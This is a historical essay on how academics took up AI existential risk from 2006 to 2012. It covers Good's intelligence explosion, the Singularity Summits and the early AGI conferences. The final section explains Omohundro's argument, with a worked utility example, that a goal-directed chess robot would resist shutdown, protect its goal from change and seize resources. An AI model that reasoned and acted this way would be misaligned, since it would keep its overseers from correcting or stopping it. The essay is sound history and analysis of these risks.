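# How academics began to take AI existential risk seriously, 2006 to 2012: conferences, David Chalmers and the evidence

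## What the worry was, and who discussed it before 2006

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that machines more capable than people will destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future. Mathematicians raised versions of the worry in the 1950s. For decades afterwards it appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and, from the 1990s, internet mailing lists. Between 2006 and 2012, a few philosophers and scientists in universities began to lecture and publish on it. The Singularity Summits, a yearly public conference on the future of AI, took place during the same years, so it is natural to ask whether conferences drew the academics to the subject.

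David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit prompted him to think about them further. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to be very interested in the prospect of machines rapidly outstripping human intelligence, but that in practice they had not been. Most of the discussion he knew of had taken place on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit outside the universities. He guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off.

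This is one philosopher's impression. He offered no count, and he hoped to bring the subject to the attention of philosophers and scientists. But he did list the exceptions he knew of, which were four academic authors, two symposia, and some activities at one Oxford institute. One of the four, the economist Robin Hanson, is listed for a piece from 2008, which leaves three authors from before 2006.

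### What could go wrong

The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Existential risks are at the far end of both scales, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually recover. Its second half matters for AI because it plausibly covers a future in which people live on forever as the subordinates of machines.

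Bostrom wrote a short paragraph on "Badly programmed superintelligence", which came fourth in his list of possible causes of sudden extinction, ordered roughly by likelihood. The first three were the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He imagined someone asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine complies by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, which kills the person who asked. Its makers gave it a goal carelessly and it had the power to pursue that goal to the end, so it didn't need to be hostile to cause the disaster.

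Bostrom, too, was surprised at how little systematic work existed on such risks. He suggested that people had only recently begun to understand the technologies involved, that the subject was speculative and crossed too many disciplines, and that people don't much like thinking about something so depressing. Chalmers's guess eight years later overlaps with the second of these explanations.

Human-level AI, which Chalmers called "AI", is a system at least as intelligent as an average human across intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, which he called "AI++", is intelligence far beyond that of any human. Chalmers required the gap to be at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Both definitions assume that intelligence exists and that one can compare how much of it very different systems have. Chalmers acknowledged that someone might deny this, and adopted the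 assumption as a simplification.

### Good's argument

Why expect anyone to get from human-level AI to something that stands to us as we stand to mice? Alan Turing had already worried about the destination. In a 1951 warning that Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quoted at length, Turing observed that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, he thought the species should feel greatly humbled. What this passage lacks is a mechanism, and the statistician I. J. Good supplied one. Good (1966), in an article that Chalmers and most other writers date to 1965, reasoned roughly as follows:

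1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at designing machines. If humans designed it, it could design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on up. Human intelligence falls far behind.

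Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Chalmers later recast Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises, so that critics could see which one they had to reject.

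Good expressed his worry about control in that condition, which writers who quote him often cut. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, although he went on to list "an end to the human race" among the dangers. James Barrat complained about the habit in a book extract on Gizmodo, and pointed out that writers also omit the opening sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. In the mid-1960s, then, Good wanted the machine built soon and was not predicting disaster.

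Good (1959) had nonetheless already described an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that it might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The later worry and its proposed remedy are both recognisable here, 47 years before the first Singularity Summit.

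### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s most people who encountered Good's idea knew it as the "singularity". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had publicised the word in 1983 and again in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought it to a wide readership in 2005. The two men meant different things by it, which caused a good deal of confusion. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Singularity Institute, distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

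The first is *accelerating change*, Kurzweil's school, which holds that technological change speeds up because each new technology helps people develop the next. In the strong form, this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that once there are minds smarter than ours, the future becomes different in kind from anything in the past. The strong form of the claim is that the future then can't be predicted at all, just as you can't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does.

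Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the *intelligence explosion*. In this view, intelligence produces technology that can in turn improve intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that this loop crosses a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does, beyond which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 more, the total would level off at ten times the first one. At 1.1, it would keep growing until some physical limit stopped it.

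Yudkowsky argued that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trends to 2099 is predicting what the event horizon would make unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will continue at a human pace, which an intelligence explosion would exceed.

Only the third sense, the intelligence explosion, leads directly to the worry about control. Accelerating change is a thesis about technology as a whole, and one can accept all of it without expecting any harm. The event horizon allows for catastrophe, but if the future is unpredictable, nobody can say that catastrophe is likely or what to do about it beforehand. An intelligence explosion begins with a particular machine, and the people who build it choose its goals, well or badly, while they still can. Vinge reached the question of control through Good's mechanism. He wrote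 that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences", since such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Chalmers used "singularity" in the third sense throughout his article.

### The academic record before 2006

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and gave his address as the mathematics department of San Diego State University. Chalmers introduced him as a science fiction writer and left him off the list of academics, but Vinge was also an academic and belongs on it.

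Hans Moravec, a professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, is on the list for his work from 1988 and 1998. He expected machines to supersede people in the coming century and called them our "mind children". He saw humans as an interim stage of evolution whose main task was to build their successors, and he did not present this as a warning.

Chalmers also missed some conversations. *Just Another Artifact*, by Bryson and Kime, describes a workshop on Darwinism and AI at Tufts University in March 1995, chaired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The participants included Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. On the second day the group discussed a world in which intelligent machines made all the critical decisions and would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. Such conversations leave few written records, so a search for publications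 will understate how many academics had encountered the idea, though it will not miss many who worked on it.

The most visible events were two symposia that Chalmers credited to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. More than 300 people filled an auditorium at Indiana University on 6 March 1999 for the first, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which was prompted by new books by Kurzweil and Moravec. Gary Chapman's Los Angeles Times column on it, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, named Rob Kling as the organiser. Kling's own announcement, which a reader forwarded to the Humanist mailing list under the title *millennarian dooms* (1999), also suggests that he was. Hofstadter taught at Indiana and may have helped organise it, but Chalmers's attribution looks incomplete at best.

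In Chapman's account, the critics mostly asked whether such machines would ever exist. Kling asked whether super-intelligent machines would grow, spring up or come from companies. He thought companies had little use for general intelligence when they needed a robot arm. He also pointed out that people's actual trouble was with "dumb" systems, as with the year 2000 bug. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, came closest to discussing the danger. He considered AI one of the great scientific challenges, but added that knowing how to split atoms is no reason to build an arsenal that could destroy life.

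Hofstadter was certainly involved in the second event. He had already organised public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, according to a Stanford News Service release, *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*. On 1 April 2000 he returned there with "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, lists the departments of philosophy and computer science among the sponsors. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, one of the panellists, later insisted in a post on The Technium, with the same name as the event, that the question was serious. But the announcement gives a university affiliation for only three of the nine people on stage, Hofstadter, Moravec and the computer scientist John Holland.

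The panel was also lopsided by design. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Hofstadter admitted that he had included no serious naysayers about whether intelligent machines were possible. The debate was therefore about the danger, and Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was more or less alone in warning of it. An audience member recalled in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) that Joy feared self-replicating nanotechnology and machines with no values to guide what they do. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all software development for the good of the world, and everyone laughed. Half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that some caution was probably wise. In what is evidently Moravec's talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he compared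 the new technologies to dynamite, trusted society to develop defences as bodies develop immune systems, and put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero".

Bostrom's papers come closest in these years to a sustained academic treatment of the risk. They run from a 1998 article on how soon superintelligence might arrive to a 2003 article on the ethics of advanced AI. The 2003 article is the source of his best-known example, a system given the task of making paperclips that ends up converting the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the 2002 paper came out in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, but the paper drew on a meeting held outside academia some years before the Summits began. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he described it as an expanded version of a talk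 he had given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit devoted to nanotechnology.

### Two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He came to fear that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and by 2005 the institute was working in Silicon Valley on what he called Friendly AI, advanced AI designed so that its goals remain good for humans. The institute launched the Singularity Summit in 2006 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

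Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which gave it the university affiliation that Yudkowsky's organisation lacked. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, its grant covered a few people for three years. Ough writes that the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with some work on the gravest dangers to humanity, and turned towards AI only in the early 2010s. It closed in April 2024.

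### Hearing, working on, agreeing

Academics could hear of the idea, work on it, or agree that the danger was real, and it is easy to mistake one of these for another. The Stanford crowd heard of it. The Integrity Papers' correspondent estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 and noticed that most of the room treated Joy's warnings as something of a nuisance, though a smaller group surrounded him in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards. Hofstadter worked on the idea through symposia and a 2005 publication but, as Chalmers noted, remained sceptical of forecasts measured in decades. Vinge agreed that the danger was real. He expected superhuman intelligence within his readers' lifetimes and called what was coming a "cataclysm".

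Moravec belongs with neither those who agreed about the danger nor those who thought machines would never leave humans behind. He had written books on the subject and accepted that they would, but he looked forward to it.

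## The Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2012: programmes, speakers and audiences

The first Singularity Summit was held on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, six years after Hofstadter's panel on spiritual robots met at the same university. Admission was free, and there was room for about 1,800 people, according to michaelroyames's listing *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006). Six more Summits followed, one a year, until 2012. The programmes of all seven show which academics were willing to appear in public at an event about the singularity, and how often anyone there talked about danger.

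### Whose event it was

*Singularity Summit*, a page on MIRI's website, lists the founders as MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. Klein's mailing-list announcement of the third Summit, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), lists Tyler Emerson instead of the institute. The difference is small, since Emerson was the institute's executive director. But in the spring of 2006 he had given a quite different account.

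*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending healthy life, described the institute as the principal driving force behind the event. Emerson wrote to the blogger that this was only partly accurate, because "it's a Stanford event organized by the Symbolic Systems Program", an interdisciplinary degree programme on people and computers, and the institute was one of several co-sponsors. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to another mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, is consistent with this. It names the programme as host and includes Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist society among the other co-sponsors. But when Emerson (2007) announced the second Summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, he said that only a small group of scientists knew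 of the central issues and that wider discussion was essential, "which is why I have created the summit".

These accounts are probably compatible. The Symbolic Systems Program was the formal host, and its associate director, Todd Davies, opened the day with Emerson and Thiel. Emerson seems to have done much of the work, since he is the first contact on the press release and Kurzweil's publicist thanked him for leading the effort with Kurzweil. In 2006 a small non-profit had an obvious reason to put the university's name first. In 2007 the institute announced itself as the organiser, and Stanford was no longer the host. It would be a stretch to call the Summits an academic initiative because of that one day, although a university programme did agree to host a public debate on superintelligence.

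### The first programme, name by name

Eleven people spoke in 2006, and three held university posts: Hofstadter of Indiana University; Bostrom, whom Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) introduced as director of the Oxford institute; and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The press release gives a question for nine of the eleven speakers, and this question is often a better guide to the talk than the title.

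The press release for Bostrom's talk, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", presented AI as a possible remedy. Its question was whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Readers of his 2002 paper would have expected to hear about the danger of badly programmed machines, and he may well have covered both subjects.

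Hofstadter asked how likely it was that a vast network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist on the list of participants, recalled in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used original cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their intelligence to computers. Emerson's release for the second Summit nevertheless quotes Hofstadter as having said at Stanford that the scientific and technological community had to try to work out what was on humanity's horizon: "Not to do so would be hugely irresponsible." An attendee who blogged about the day in *Is the singularity near?* thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. In an interview relayed by Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, "it certainly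 would spell the end of human life". He doubted the forecasts and disliked what they described but wanted people to study them, so a count of believers would omit him.

Thrun talked about Stanley, the car his team had used to win a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. The same attendee noticed that Thrun said little about the singularity itself and used the car to show what AI could do at the time.

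The other eight spoke as inventors, writers, activists or futurists. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, asked whether the takeoff would be soft (gradual) or hard (rapid), and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky asked how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. In a newspaper preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he had said that the outcome could be very good or very bad depending on whether people got it right. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology non-profit, asked how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through. In her abstract, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc, moi*, she named both machine intelligence and advanced nanotechnology as sources of "mind-boggling change". Eric Drexler spoke on nanotechnology and John Smart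 on theories of accelerating change. Max More asked whether emotional and ethical intelligence would keep up with people's expanding cognitive abilities, and the novelist Cory Doctorow asked whether technology would serve us or control us.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben joined from Maine as a life-size 3D image. His talk, "Being good enough", mostly addressed people who want to live for ever. According to the blog posts collected in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, he argued that people were less happy than they had been 50 years earlier. One of those bloggers thought that the loudest applause of the day went to "those with the most reactionary views". If that is right, a good part of the audience sided with the doubters.

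### Places, audiences and the end of the series

Kurzweil's publicist claimed that the first Summit filled more than 1,800 seats and left another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The seat count matches the capacity of the hall.

Estimates of attendance at the 2007 summit vary. Omohundro (2007), who spoke at the event and sat on the institute's advisory board, put it at about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets, in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. Bailey (2007), who covered the summit for the magazine Reason in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, saw "600 or so". Abate (2007) expected more than 700 in the San Francisco Chronicle's preview, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, and the Associated Press reported "hundreds" in *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007).

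The organisers limited registration to 500 in 2008, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that the event sold out. In 2009 the Summit moved to New York, and more than 800 people attended, according to Myers's report for Forbes, *Machine Intelligence* (2009).

| Year | Date and place | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | The future of "superintelligence" | More than 1,800 (claim by Kurzweil's publicist) |
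| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | AI and the Future of Humanity | About 1,000 (Omohundro, an adviser to the organisers); about 600 (Bailey) |
| 2008 | 25 October, Montgomery Theater, San Jose | Opportunity, Risk, Leadership | 500 (The Daily Grail) |
| 2009 | 3–4 October, 92nd Street Y, New York | Thinking About Thinking | More than 800 (Myers) |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | Science, technology and the future (description of the whole series) | "Over 800" (organisers' claim for the whole series) |
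| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | As for 2010 | As for 2010 |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | As for 2010 | As for 2010 |

The figure in the last three rows comes from MIRI, which claims that the event "regularly attracts over 800 scientists, entrepreneurs, academics, and other thinkers". This cannot be true of 2008, when attendance was limited to 500, and Bailey's estimate makes it doubtful for 2007. It may be true of the later years, but MIRI does not say how many of the 800 were academics.

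Tickets were free in 2006 but cost $50 in 2007 and $498 for the weekend in 2009, which presumably changed who came. A curious student could easily drop in on a free day at a university campus. At the New York Summit, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. A blogger covering the same weekend live for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, remarked on the variety of people the singularity attracted, including a British cabin maker who lived on Long Island.

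The 2012 Summit was the last the institute ran. That December it sold the event, along with its own name and web domain, to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that offers courses on new technologies. Peter Diamandis had announced the plan for Singularity University at the 2008 Summit, and the two organisations were already producing the conference together by the time of the sale.

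### How many academics, and how much about danger

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* covers 2006 to 2011, and MIRI's page covers all seven years. Each fills gaps in the other. For instance, MIRI's page has two talks from 2010 that the *Comprehensive List* lacks. The two disagree about who gave the 2007 talk "Superstition and Forgetfulness", and Bailey's report confirms MIRI's attribution to Sam Adams of IBM rather than the ethicist Wendell Wallach. Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* also gives that year's programme with affiliations, and adds a talk by the DNA researcher Ned Seeman.

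The table below counts every talk with its own title, including joint talks and interviews with a single guest, but not openings, follow-up remarks, panels or debates. A speaker counts as having a university post if an announcement, programme or report from around the time of the event places them at a university or college. Independent research institutes do not count.

A talk counts as "plainly" about danger from AI if its title links AI to risk or refers to ways of keeping AI friendly or under control. The wider count adds talks whose titles could refer to such danger, and talks that an announcement or press report shows dealt with it. Danger here means loss of life or of human control, so Marshall Brain's 2008 talk on robots and unemployment is excluded. The counts also exclude talks whose titles only promise a good outcome, such as Ben Goertzel's "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity".

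| Year | Speakers with a university post | Talks | Plainly about danger from AI | Wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3 of 11 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 2007 | 2 of 19 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 2008 | 3 of 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 11 of 25 | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| 2010 | — | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | — | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| 2012 | — | 16 | 1 | 2 |

The lists for 2010 to 2012 give no affiliations, which is why those years have dashes. Academics did speak in those years, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski.

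The numbers for the first four years are minimums, because publicity often identified people by their books or companies. Klein's 2008 announcement introduced James Miller only as the author of a forthcoming book on singularity economics. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), an attendee's account, lists him as an associate professor at Smith College. The other two academics that year, Cynthia Breazeal and Neil Gershenfeld, were MIT professors (Modha, 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008*). The 2007 figure comes from a single press release and is the most likely to be too low.

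The wider count is also a matter of judgement, and someone else might classify a few talks differently. For 2006 it adds Hofstadter, Kurzweil, Peterson and Yudkowsky to Bostrom, based on the questions in the press release. For 2007 it adds James Hughes and Stephen Omohundro. According to Bailey, Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would behave like an ultra-rational economic agent and that its drive to acquire resources could bring it into dangerous competition with humans. For 2009 it includes Yudkowsky on "giant risks", Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, and Chalmers, who spent part of his talk on confining an AI to a simulated world. For 2011 and 2012 it adds two talks with ambiguous titles, David Brin's on why making gods would bother anybody and Vinge's "Who's Afraid of First Movers?"

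Still, no reasonable way of classifying the talks would make the Summits conferences on existential risk. Seven of the 132 talks were plainly about danger from AI, or 18 on the wider count. There were none in 2008, the year the organisers put "Risk" in the theme. Yudkowsky was listed as a speaker that summer, but neither record of the talks includes one by him. Speakers that year covered personal genomics, Intel's chips, IBM's simulation of a rat brain and the X Prize. A 2010 talk described how a strain of mouse regenerates, and three talks in 2011 were about Watson, the IBM computer that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The headline of *Human Immortality*, Mic's report on the 2012 Summit, reflects this mixture. At the top of the article, lines about not dying and re-engineering the genome come before one that calls friendly AI the key to saving the world.

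Few of the academics raised the danger either. Between 2006 and 2009, people with a known university post made 19 appearances, and only three, by Bostrom, Hofstadter and Chalmers, are in the wider count. The rest mostly talked about their own research. Breazeal, for example, showed a video of a robot that could act on what it inferred people believed, but this did not reveal her views on superintelligence. Wood reported spontaneous applause, while Singularity Hub's writer, whose summary The Daily Grail relayed, called the day's demonstrations of social and emotional machines "downright pitiful".

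This limits what one can infer from a programme. An academic who agrees to speak at a conference named after the singularity has heard of the idea and does not mind being associated with it. At least eleven academics did so in a single weekend in 2009, including a labour economist and a DNA chemist who might otherwise have had little reason to share a stage with Yudkowsky. The programmes are therefore good evidence that the speakers had been exposed to the idea, but they don't show whether the speakers stayed to hear one another. The attendee who blogged about Stanford in 2006 thought Drexler looked bored and noticed that he did not come back after lunch.

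A list of talks can't show whether the Summits changed anyone's mind, because it doesn't record what people believed before or afterwards. Bostrom, Hofstadter, Vinge and Robin Hanson had all written about superintelligent machines before they spoke at a Summit, so the Summits did not introduce them to the subject. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, expressed doubts about accelerating progress in 2007 and spoke about data in 2012, a topic that doesn't indicate whether his views had changed. There is probably also a selection effect, because people who accept such an invitation differ from those who decline it.

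The share of speakers with university posts rose from about a fifth in 2008 to more than two fifths in 2009, so the longer programme can't fully explain the increase in academics. But by then the institute had a new president, Michael Vassar, and had moved the event across the country. Because the organisers chose whom to invite, the change may reflect his preferences more than academic opinion.

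### Dissent on stage and off

Three days before the first Summit, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, Bill Hibbard, complained that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, had read the speakers' statements and went through the likeliest candidates:

- Bostrom had been very clear about the need to avoid existential threats and might support regulation, but Hibbard knew of nothing he had written in favour of regulating AI.
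- Kurzweil wanted regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology. For AI he was pessimistic, on the grounds that a greater intelligence would always get round the measures of a lesser one.
- Yudkowsky saw the danger and, in Hibbard's view, had only contempt for regulation. Hibbard believed that the institute hoped to build a friendly machine before governments had time to react.
- McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, which Hibbard thought would be both shameful and politically impossible.

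Hibbard thought regulation needed a popular movement behind it, like the environmental and consumer safety movements, and that treaties could cover intelligent weapons. He asked why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes spoke the following year, though possibly not because of Hibbard's complaint. According to Bailey, Hughes suggested that if AIs were so dangerous, perhaps only governments should own them, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey distrusted governments with such a technology and doubted that anyone could permanently stop determined people from building it in secret.

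In the comments under Fight Aging!'s post about the first Summit, Michael Anissimov defended the institute by saying that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip Werking asked why, in that case, they were in such a hurry, and quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. The institute now aimed to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if it was, to build it, though he admitted that he was not confident that an intelligence explosion would go well. Werking said that he now understood the institute's intentions somewhat better, but still saw a "curious tension" between the pessimism and the activism. He had a point, since the institute had started out wanting to speed AI up and its public change of position was still incomplete.

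The doubters who spoke after 2006 were more interested in whether the forecasts were sound. Norvig observed in 2007 that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and that neither output growth nor life expectancy showed any sign of acceleration. Kurzweil answered that his claims were about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much more a computer can do for the same money. A year later the science journalist John Horgan listed fields in which progress had been flat, such as nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness, and accused believers of using rhetoric "more appropriate to religion than science". Kurzweil conceded that not every technology grows exponentially but said that medicine was becoming an information science and would soon progress like one. Wood, who was in the audience, found Kurzweil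 persuasive and went home expecting that any serious business plan would soon need a section on the singularity.

These were good objections to Kurzweil's thesis of accelerating change, but they do little to weaken Good's thesis of an intelligence explosion. A century of steady growth without machines that can design better machines is almost no evidence of what would happen once such machines existed. Audiences heard the case against an intelligence explosion, or against its being dangerous, only in pieces. In 2009 the only talk whose title mentioned critics was Kurzweil's "Critics of the Singularity".

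The press that year was curious but not very impressed. The New Atlantis found the first day's talks mostly "rather dry and technical" and suspected that many speakers were reusing old talks with a few words about the singularity at either end, which fits the counts above. Its blogger thought Chalmers gave by far the best talk of the day because it directly addressed what would determine whether a singularity happens, but found his ethical remarks "rather suspect". The New Atlantis still had Chalmers at the top of its list when the videos came out in November.

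Salamon's opening talk on the intelligence explosion, the Summit's main talk on danger, made less of an impression on at least two writers because they already knew its themes. The New Atlantis blogger considered it a fairly standard speech on promise and peril. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a post for Discover magazine, was not surprised by it because he had talked to Salamon before and knew the institute's general line.

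Other reporters, writing for general readers, tended to treat the subject lightly. In an extract that Ross edited, Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics thought all of this was much harder than the speakers suggested, and promised to unplug any computer that started improving itself and take a baseball bat to it. Myers looked for a computer scientist who had stayed away and found Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student at Berkeley. He told her that AI comparable to a human was nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with, at Berkeley or elsewhere, had ever mentioned the singularity. He was one student, and she may have chosen him for the quote, but he had not heard a colleague bring it up even though the Summit had been held within an hour or so of his department for three years, with press coverage each time.

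## Research conferences and the papers written for them

Researchers spoke at the Summits by invitation. At research conferences, authors submit papers, the organisers decide which to accept, and the accepted papers usually go into a volume of proceedings, where other people can cite or criticise them. From 2008 onwards, people who worried about AI took part in several such conferences, and a few university philosophers replied to them in print. The papers are therefore better evidence than the Summit programmes of which arguments academics encountered, although most of the papers' authors had already decided that the danger was real.

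### The conferences on artificial general intelligence

Most AI researchers in the 2000s built systems for particular jobs. A smaller group still hoped to build human-level AI, which they called artificial general intelligence (AGI). After a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, they set up a yearly conference on AGI. The first took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Pei Wang, Stan Franklin and Ben Goertzel, who also spoke at the Summits, edited the proceedings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, sponsored the Memphis conference and the next three, in Arlington, in Lugano and at Google's headquarters in California. Kurzweil became a co-sponsor in 2009, so the conferences and the Summits shared a backer as well as speakers.

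People came to these conferences to discuss how to build such machines, and danger was a side subject. Stephen Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, had ten minutes to talk about it at a workshop after the main conference in Memphis. He had already given a public talk about his work on self-improving systems at the Summit in September 2007, and by the end of that November he had posted *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) on his website. The paper takes up ten pages of the Memphis proceedings.

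### Omohundro's chess-playing robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources from others unless its designers were very careful. In his Memphis talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

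The argument starts by assuming that the robot is goal-directed, which means that it takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Omohundro didn't mind what the goal was, or whether the designers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Economists have a standard way to write this down. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number that measures how desirable it is, and the system estimates how probable each outcome is if it takes a given action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

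expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

For the chess robot, U might be the number of games it wins against good opponents. Omohundro derived several "drives" from this, meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

**Self-preservation.** A robot that is switched off wins no games. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it estimates it will win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but that there is a 50 per cent chance someone will switch it off before it wins any. Its expected total is 500. If guarding its plug cut the chance of a shutdown to 1 per cent, but took up time in which it could have won 10 games, its expected total would rise to 0.99 × 990, or about 980. The robot therefore guards the plug, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or told it to protect itself.

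Suppose the owner of a chess-playing robot decides that it should play draughts too. The robot can predict that with the new goal it would spend less time on chess and win fewer games. It can judge this future only by its present goal, which makes the change look bad and gives the robot a reason to protect that goal. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues made the same point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), using Gandhi as an example. He doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to.

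Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that systems would protect their goals. A utility function might refer to itself, so that the system does best by rewriting it. The function might also take up so much memory that the system does better by deleting the parts it never expects to use. He thought both cases unlikely in practice. Carl Shulman, a researcher who later worked with the Singularity Institute, had suggested the third. In a conflict, a system might adopt the goal of taking revenge even when doing so harms itself, and then reveal this to its opponent, who would have good reason to believe the threat.

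Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, meaning space, time, matter and usable energy. More computers would let the chess robot analyse positions more deeply, and money would buy more computers. The harm comes from the designers leaving out any reason not to take computers or money from someone else, since the goal of winning at chess doesn't supply one.

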